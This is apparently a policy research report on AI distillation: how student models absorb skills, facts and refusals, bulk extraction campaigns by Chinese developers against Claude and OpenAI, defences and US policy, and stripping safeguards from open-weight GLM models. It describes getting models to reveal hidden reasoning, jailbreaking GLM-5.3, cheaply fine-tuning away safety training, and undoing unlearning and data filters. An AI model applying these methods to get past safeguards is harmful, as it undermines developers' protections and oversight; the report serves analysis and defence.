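The students were trained on little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates around 4 billion tokens, and CNAS cites another Epoch estimate of 6.4 billion. Either figure is about a thousandth of the data in a large pretraining run. Epoch AI also says the students learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples. If DeepSeek's paper is right, an outsider with enough of R1's text could have made much the same models.

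### How much compute a teacher saves

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used the R1 students to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation replaces. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. Epoch AI is wary of the large gap between these estimates and suspects that results on single benchmarks exaggerate the benefit.

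The evidence on how well distillation transfers broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

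Epoch AI guesses, with what it says is low confidence, that a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute could use distillation to shrink the gap several-fold but not close it. Distillation can save much more compute if the developer wants only a narrow capability, such as finding software flaws. Many controls are meant to stop developers from acquiring such capabilities.

### Skills, facts and habits

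*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared what a student model learns from worked solutions with what it learns from final answers alone. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and the teachers were three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 0.76 per cent before this training, 3.43 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on the worked solutions. The solutions helped far less on the harder MATH test, where the student scored 11.25 per cent after training on final answers alone and 16.33 per cent after training on solutions from Claude, the best teacher.

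The student's starting score on GSM8K was below one per cent, which suggests that the untrained model wasn't setting out its answers in a usable form. Some of its large gain probably came from learning to work step by step at all. The small rise on MATH is a better guide to how much new mathematical ability the student acquired.

Facts seem to pass less easily than skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them. One teacher had learned 809 question-and-answer pairs about things that became public in 2026, after the student's original training data ended. Another had learned from solutions to competition mathematics. Both teachers and the student came from the same starting model, so they differed only in training. The student picked up the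 mathematical skill but not the new facts, probably because the teacher corrects only what the student writes, and the student almost never writes a name it hasn't seen.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a second experiment with a similar result. It distilled into a model with one billion weights between pretraining and post-training. Compared with ordinary next-token training, standard distillation methods improved the student's reasoning but made it worse at recalling facts. The larger teachers knew more than the student, so gaps in their knowledge can't explain the loss. A modified method improved both reasoning and recall at this stage, as moderate distillation did during pretraining, so the trade-off may be a weakness of current methods rather than a permanent barrier.

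A developer can also get facts from a teacher by asking for them and training on the answers. But this takes a request for each piece of knowledge, and safeguards may block the dangerous requests. So a capability that depends mostly on specialised facts, such as the details of a laboratory protocol, may be harder to distil than one that depends mostly on reasoning.

Distillation passes on some working habits more fully than others. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling airline and retail customer-service tasks with software tools. The Qwen model copied almost perfectly how Claude's tool calls depended on one another, with similarity on that measure rising by 0.27, to 0.99. Two other measures of similarity in tool use rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. The Qwen model's written replies also became more like those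 of DeepSeek's R1, which had supplied none of the data, apparently because good training examples make any model more fluent. A resemblance between two models is therefore weak evidence that one learned from the other.

Distillation preserves refusals poorly. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared small students trained on a teacher's answers with control models trained on human answers to the same prompts. Where the original model had refused reliably, both kinds of training led it to give stereotyped answers to questions it used to decline, and distillation had the larger effect. This supports the theoretical argument that a student inherits competence more easily than restraint. These refusals concerned stereotypes, though, and refusals to help with weapons might be more or less robust.

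### How good the student already was

Distillation can make a competent model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared different students only after distillation, without comparing each student's performance before and after. It trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on teachers' reasoning and tested them on five mathematical benchmarks. In most configurations, the training lowered the student's scores. These models had already learned to reason during their own extensive training, and imitating a teacher's reasoning could disrupt that ability.

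*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found a similar contrast. Its method failed to improve an already competent Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on hard competition problems, even after the researchers varied the loss, the teacher's size and the software. The same method raised a weaker Qwen2.5 model from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent on GSM8K and, using a teacher no larger than the student, a Phi-4 model from 67 to 74 per cent on MATH-500. The researchers warn that these cases differ in student ability, test difficulty and model family, so they don't isolate the cause.

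A student model can be too small to benefit from a better teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that calls a model between 3 and 85 times in a branching pattern. More calls nearly always improved the teacher but did not clearly improve a student with 1.7 billion weights. That student stayed below its teacher even when it was trained for longer, on different data mixes, or with every weight updated. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher. A developer can therefore move some of the benefit of elaborate software around a model into the weights of a single larger model.

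The best model is not always the best teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) includes cases from pretraining in which a student outscored a weaker teacher on most tests. Lambert reports that the leading open projects on reasoning data have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model, often a surprising choice, tends to work better. If so, keeping the best model away from distillers may slow them less than expected, especially when good open-weight teachers are available.

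Lambert thinks distillation helps a strong developer most in a field where it has no training material yet, such as research-level physics problems, because a first set of the teacher's solutions gets its model started. That would explain why distillation can be nearly useless for improving a competent student model's school mathematics but valuable to the same developer elsewhere. It would probably also be valuable for acquiring a dangerous skill that a rival has just demonstrated.

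### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Student models sometimes pick up things that appear nowhere in their training text, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure and examines why it works. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away every answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune another copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it is more likely to say "cat".

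The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it generates. One hypothesis is that some tokens are entangled inside a model, so making one more probable unavoidably makes certain unrelated ones more probable too. A student with the same starting weights would have the same entanglements, so training it to reproduce the numbers would also strengthen its preference for cats. A model with different starting weights would have different entanglements.

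Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. Cloud's team had trained its open-weight students with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and learns only a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. With a teacher that favoured wolves, the chance that a Qwen student mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, then fell to 22 per cent at rank 256. It stayed at about 13 per cent if the testers left out the standard opening instruction used with the training examples. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. They couldn't check OpenAI's models, on which Cloud's team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

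Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, so it is mainly a concern for developers who distil their own models. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by the interpretability company CTGT, is consistent with this. The DeepSeek teacher showed strong political censorship, with a gap of 45 points between paired questions, but every GPT-OSS student that CTGT trained on its answers stayed within one point of its original score. The training data contained nothing politically sensitive to China, however, so the test doesn't cover a student that trains directly on censored answers. The subliminal learning experiments concern preferences, and they give no reason to think that a skill such as hacking could pass through lists of numbers.

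### Distillation's share of Chinese progress

Chinese developers have collected American models' answers on a large scale, but sources disagree about how much this explains their progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reported on 17 November 2026. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

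Outsiders can't settle this by training the same Chinese model with and without distilled data, and CNAS warns that the result of such a test could soon be out of date as methods change. A run without distilled data would also be hard to define. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data when pretraining the base model behind R1, but that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

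*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants action against the practice, compares the two countries' best models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains but, like CNAS, finds that test scores can't distinguish them from gains due to distillation.

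People who build models tend to give distillation a modest role. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. It attributes the large improvements to later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert agrees, and expects distillation's share to keep shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Both work for organisations that train on other models' outputs, so they have some interest in understating distillation's role, while officials seeking tighter controls have some interest in overstating it. But their account of training matches DeepSeek's, and in light of it the claim that distillation is the main cause seems too strong for recent models.

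In April 2026, the White House wrote that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If he is right, either GLM's developers made substantial improvements of their own or distillation is less limited than the White House thought. The experiments in which student models outperform their teachers are consistent with both explanations.

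CNAS sees China's relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written training data as a further sign of dependence. The Zyphra developer instead attributes it to models being vastly cheaper than people and easier to manage, and he suspects the industry could grow quickly if Chinese companies needed it. Distillation may therefore account for more of China's present progress than China would lose without it. A developer cut off from American models could hire experts, learn from open-weight teachers or do more reinforcement learning, though each would take some money and time.

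## Stopping extraction through the API: campaigns, countermeasures and results

A developer that sells access to a model through an API can keep the weights perfectly secure and still supply a rival with training data. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and improve their own models. Stronger protection for the weights would have made no difference, because the developers needed only the answers. Anthropic could have stopped them only by finding the accounts or by making the answers less useful for training.

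### The reported campaigns

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three developers made over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning.

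Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

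Google and OpenAI also published reports that month. Lawfare mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI accused Chinese developers of trying to recreate its whole training pipeline. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a later attempt, which began in early July 2026, to extract the reasoning that its models keep out of their final answers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

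Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), gave much larger numbers and described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had ever measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

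Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers thought they were reading answers from its Kimi model. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude through intermediary services. Closing an account doesn't recover answers that someone has already saved and sold.

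On 8 September the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory on these campaigns with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this extraction "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described Chinese government awareness as "likely", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns.

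China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American companies distil from Chinese models.

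The ministry is right that distillation is normal practice, and both Anthropic and the US agencies accept this. But the American complaint is also about false identities, stolen payment details and breaches of the seller's terms, which the ministry's reply doesn't address. An American company that distils from a Chinese open-weight model doesn't need fake accounts, because it can download the model. Chen and Li's other objection, that the advisory came without published evidence, is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't inspect the server logs and the companies that hold them have a commercial interest in the outcome.

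### How much data the exchanges contained

Counts of exchanges are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how long the exchanges were. Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens, an average of roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, Epoch AI's higher estimate for the R1 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its student models is 6.4 billion tokens. The table applies Lambert's average to each developer's exchanges.

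| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Tokens at Lambert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | Reported February 2026 | 120–325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reported February 2026 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 4–10 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.4–3.8 trillion |
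| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July 2026 | 220–575 billion |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | 110–300 billion |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the companies, had by far the smallest share in February. Its exchanges would have filled a fifth to three fifths of one fine-tuning set like R1's. That might be enough to run an experiment or fill a particular gap, but it can't explain DeepSeek's whole position. MiniMax had enough for at least 19 such sets. Most of the 16 million total was MiniMax's traffic, so the total is poor evidence against DeepSeek.

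According to the July figure, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had reported in February. But data collected in July 2026 can't have helped train models that DeepSeek released before then.

These token figures are probably too high as estimates of training data, at least for some companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek used part of their traffic to serve customers, and Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of its traffic. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. A long coding session also contains far more tokens than a request for a grade, so Lambert's average may be badly wrong for any one company. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the agencies say DeepSeek also targeted Gemini, GPT and Grok.

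The evidence that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is therefore uneven. The claim is most plausible for Alibaba, because of the volume of transcripts and because Anthropic says they went into three successive versions of Qwen. Neither of Anthropic's reports gives a count for StepFun.

Volume is also a poor guide to which capabilities a student model acquires. Anthropic reports that in its research, distilling a frontier model could help a student achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which helps with almost any task. Anthropic gives no figures, and the earlier experiments on facts suggest that the student would still need to get the specialised knowledge from somewhere. But if the finding holds up, a filter that blocks dangerous questions won't fully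 prevent the transfer of dangerous capabilities, because ordinary coding and reasoning answers would still contribute to them.

### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

Identity checks are the most obvious defence. Anthropic can make users verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which extractors had exploited most, so honest students, researchers and small companies now face more checks. The checks don't reliably catch someone using an API key stolen from a real customer, and that customer may lose service while the company resolves the problem.

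A second defence is to hide the model's reasoning, and Claude now shows only a summary of it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because such changes were a common way to extract the hidden reasoning. This restriction also gives legitimate developers less flexibility.

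Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives users of a way to check how it reached its answer. OpenAI acknowledged disadvantages when it began hiding its models' reasoning in 2024, and listed competitive advantage among its motives. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reports that one user received a warning email just for writing "internal reasoning" in a prompt. The protection is also imperfect. One developer tested more than twelve thousand requests on Claude, each with a different technique, to see which would reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

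Extraction is hard to detect from traffic because each request can look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest extraction. The volume per account can also be low. The 16 million exchanges in the February report average fewer than 700 per account. In one later ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

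A detector that judged accounts one at a time would wrongly flag many ordinary customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extractors control 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts. If the detector catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 21,600 extractor accounts and about 49,900 ordinary ones. Anthropic therefore tries to connect suspicious accounts to a single organisation before it acts, which should produce fewer false alarms but takes longer.

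False alarms matter more if the company doesn't tell the user. The US agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without informing them, while letting legitimate researchers know. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A customer whose account is closed can at least appeal. A silently altered answer could be much more harmful than a refusal to someone who relies on it for engineering or medical work.

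Finally, companies can share technical indicators of extraction, as Anthropic does with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. This helps because the same intermediaries often serve several extractors. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But sharing could also spread a mistaken flag on a customer from one provider to others, and smaller providers may not be able to use the indicators. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, says many smaller providers lack the expertise to build effective defences, and recommends that the US standards agency NIST develop a common framework.

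### Washington's response

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the administration planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences. Kratsios also predicted that as defences improved, developers who relied on distillation would find they had built on "fragile foundations". Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI developers.

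The memorandum imposed no penalties. IAPS argues that penalties matter most, because the extractors presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service but expected to lose little compared with what they gained. A company can ban an account, but it can do little to a business in another country that opens a new one.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced on 15 April, targets foreign adversaries who extract "key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models. The government would have to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and could then impose sanctions on them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously a week after it was introduced. It was still pending in July, when the Center for Data Innovation's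 *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) proposed changes so that it wouldn't discourage legitimate research. The bill lapses if the current Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027.

Supporters want a new law because the existing ones are poorly suited to extraction. The Center for Data Innovation thinks the main federal statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against coordinated extraction on this scale. IAPS suggests using a 2022 law that requires sanctions for serious trade secret theft, but concedes that treating capabilities extracted through an API as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

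Export law has a larger gap, since the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export. Its June 2026 letter made an exception only for Fable and Mythos, but the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September mostly targeted its Opus models. IAPS also wants the government to put the extractors on the Entity List. American suppliers would then need a licence, which is normally refused, to send them controlled goods or software. That would restrict their supply of chips, but under the traditional reading it wouldn't clearly stop anyone from selling them remote access to models.

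Even a licence requirement covering every API would depend on the seller recognising a foreign customer. Extractors already work hard to disguise who they are, so the government would still rely on the companies to detect them.

### Whether blocking has slowed anyone down

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.AI tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable by collecting its solutions to security challenges. Fable has stronger safeguards in this area than Anthropic's other models on general sale, and Anthropic says these degraded the attempt until Z.AI gave up. Z.AI's employees then collected the same kind of material from the older Opus 4.6 and from another American developer's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

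Anthropic saw no extraction attempts against Mythos, which isn't available to the general public, but that protection also keeps the model from nearly all legitimate users.

The best evidence that blocking has delayed whole models comes from a Reuters story of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work.

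Moonshot responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead. These models may be less useful to Moonshot, since it would presumably have chosen them earlier otherwise, but the loss shrinks whenever another company releases a comparable model with weaker defences. One developer's safeguards can therefore delay distillation only for as long as its competitors' safeguards allow.

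The sources are anonymous, and for each company only one person links the delay to the safeguards. Models are often late for other reasons, and GLM-5.5 is an ambitious model with about 3 trillion weights. Still, the account is credible because it fits Anthropic's independent description of Z.AI abandoning Fable, and because a Chinese insider has no obvious reason to invent a claim that rivals' defences are working. It also counts against the view that distillation hardly matters to these companies. So far it supports a delay of a month or two, only part of which is due to the safeguards.

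Delaying a model doesn't necessarily delay the capability, either. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is correct, customers got much of what they might have expected from the delayed flagship.

The longer delays in the Reuters story are forecasts, and they depend more on computing power than on distillation. On 19 November, in the same document that ended the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone supplying such chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and certain other countries with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia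 H100 processors. One of Reuters' sources said this could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it lost that access entirely, it would expect the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, with its next flagship, Kimi K4, arriving around mid-2027. It is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

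The rule should do more against large new models than against distillation itself. Its limit is somewhat below the 1,024 processors the Olmo team used for most of its pretraining, and a developer would need far more than that to train a model of GLM-5.5's size in a reasonable time. But at the speed the Olmo team achieved, 750 processors could fine-tune an existing model with 32 billion weights on one pass through a 6.4-billion-token set of answers in about an hour and a half. A developer that already has the answers and an open-weight model to train on them could therefore stay well under the limit.

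## Fine-tuning and synthetic data: restoring what was withheld

Fine-tuning released weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into them, bring out an ability the model already has but uses unreliably, or add an ability the model lacked. The prices that researchers and officials quote are mostly for removing safeguards and are a poor guide to the cost of adding a new ability.

Restoring an ability costs more when training has to supply more information. A model that refuses a request often has the answer in its weights, so a small number of examples is enough to train it to respond. To make an unreliable ability reliable, a developer needs many practice tasks and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A missing ability may require data containing information the model lacks, and getting that data can be harder than paying for the compute.

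### Removing safeguards

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gathers several published results on safety training. One team undid it in Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta released in 2023, for under $200 of compute. Another team undid safety training with about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may damage the safeguards without meaning to. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, although the developer still holds the weights and can withdraw the service.

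GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a more recent case. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put it at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Many individuals could afford either sum. The cost is higher than for Llama 2 probably because GLM-5.3 has about ten times as many weights (753 billion), not because its safeguards are tougher.

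Someone who wanted to misuse GLM-5.3 might not have to pay even that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government body had found similar gaps in the previous model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to work on any of ten exploit-writing tasks. (An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

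Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model produces a new weights file, but the new file's dangerous capabilities were already in the original. These safeguards mostly stop people who don't try hard to get around them. A developer who wants to publish weights and still deny a capability to determined users has to keep the capability out of the weights and prevent others from adding it later.

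### GLM-5.3 and its unchanged base model

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company built the new model from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and results on tests of building exploits more than doubled. In July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only five weeks after the date on that assessment. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 as released turned out to be a poor guide to what a developer could make from the same base.

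*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai trained the model. The company expanded the reinforcement learning it had used for GLM-5.2 by adding many more simulated workspaces in which the model attempted tasks. In one, the model had to find out why a training program had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix worked and hadn't made the results worse. Z.ai's staff couldn't build enough of these workspaces, so they had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, write the scoring.

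It is unclear whether this training brought out abilities that the base model already had or added new ones. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to strengthen. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 2,000 attempts should yield about ten successes to train on. If it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reward, and the developer has to provide worked solutions, set easier problems first or give credit for partial progress. This extra work is a large part of why adding an ability costs more than bringing one out.

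Some of the evidence suggests that Z.ai mainly brought out abilities the model already had. The model's general knowledge seems to have changed little. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, and DeepLearning.AI reports 91.7 per cent for GLM-5.3. But different testers produced the two scores, and a model that already answers nine in ten questions correctly has little room to improve. GLM-5.3 also scored well below other leading models on a separate test of factual knowledge, as one would expect if post-training had taught it ways of working more than facts.

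Z.ai deliberately added security data and rewarded the model for finding software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) likewise reports that the company trained it on practice hacking tasks. Z.ai had also collected solutions to security challenges from Claude Opus 4.6, so some of what it added may have come from that model. On one of Anthropic's hardest exploit-building tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 4 per cent. This suggests a new ability but doesn't establish one, because a model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would score zero on 100 independent tasks about one time in twenty.

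GLM-5.3 is probably a mixture of the two. Researchers could find out more by running GLM-5.2 thousands of times on tasks that only GLM-5.3 solves, and checking whether it ever succeeds. They would also want to see the training data, which Z.ai hasn't disclosed. Z.ai doesn't seem to have planned the full result. It wanted a model better at finding flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected.

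All this certainly cost more than $1,200. Z.ai needed a strong base model, a large supply of tasks with reliable scoring, and engineers who could keep the model from cheating on those tasks. But anyone with those resources could have started from GLM-5.2's weights, which were free to download under a permissive licence.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Developers have two main ways to make a model ignorant of a subject. They can filter documents on the subject out of the training data before pretraining, or they can train the model on everything and then use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the knowledge. Unlearning may, for instance, train the model to predict texts on the subject badly, or push its internal activity towards random values whenever it reads one.

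Unlearning takes less compute, since it needs no new pretraining, but it doesn't last. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that other researchers have consistently undone such methods with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. They quote Jain and colleagues' earlier explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities and leaves them in place. A little more fine-tuning can then remove the wrapper.

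O'Brien's team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering would hold up better. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only how they filtered the data. They used facts from a public multiple-choice test as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. These facts relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves.

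Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for blocked terms and passes any with fewer than two, which was about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small language model then checks whether each remaining document concerns the subject. The filtering took less than one per cent of the compute used for training, so saving compute is little reason to skip it. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught.

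The test was flawed because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the four options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

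The filtered models showed substantial resistance to relearning the withheld subject, even when fine-tuned on texts about it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance of the subject.

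Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. Circuit breaking, one of the post-training methods, made this harder by disrupting how the model processes such passages, so the two defences work well together. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which limits how much this weakness matters.

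### The price of undoing a filter

The ten thousand steps of fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in the models' original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs $50. They conclude that someone could reverse the filter for under $100. This goes a little further than the original result, because O'Brien and colleagues reported how long the models resisted, not that they had fully caught up by the end, so full recovery might cost more.

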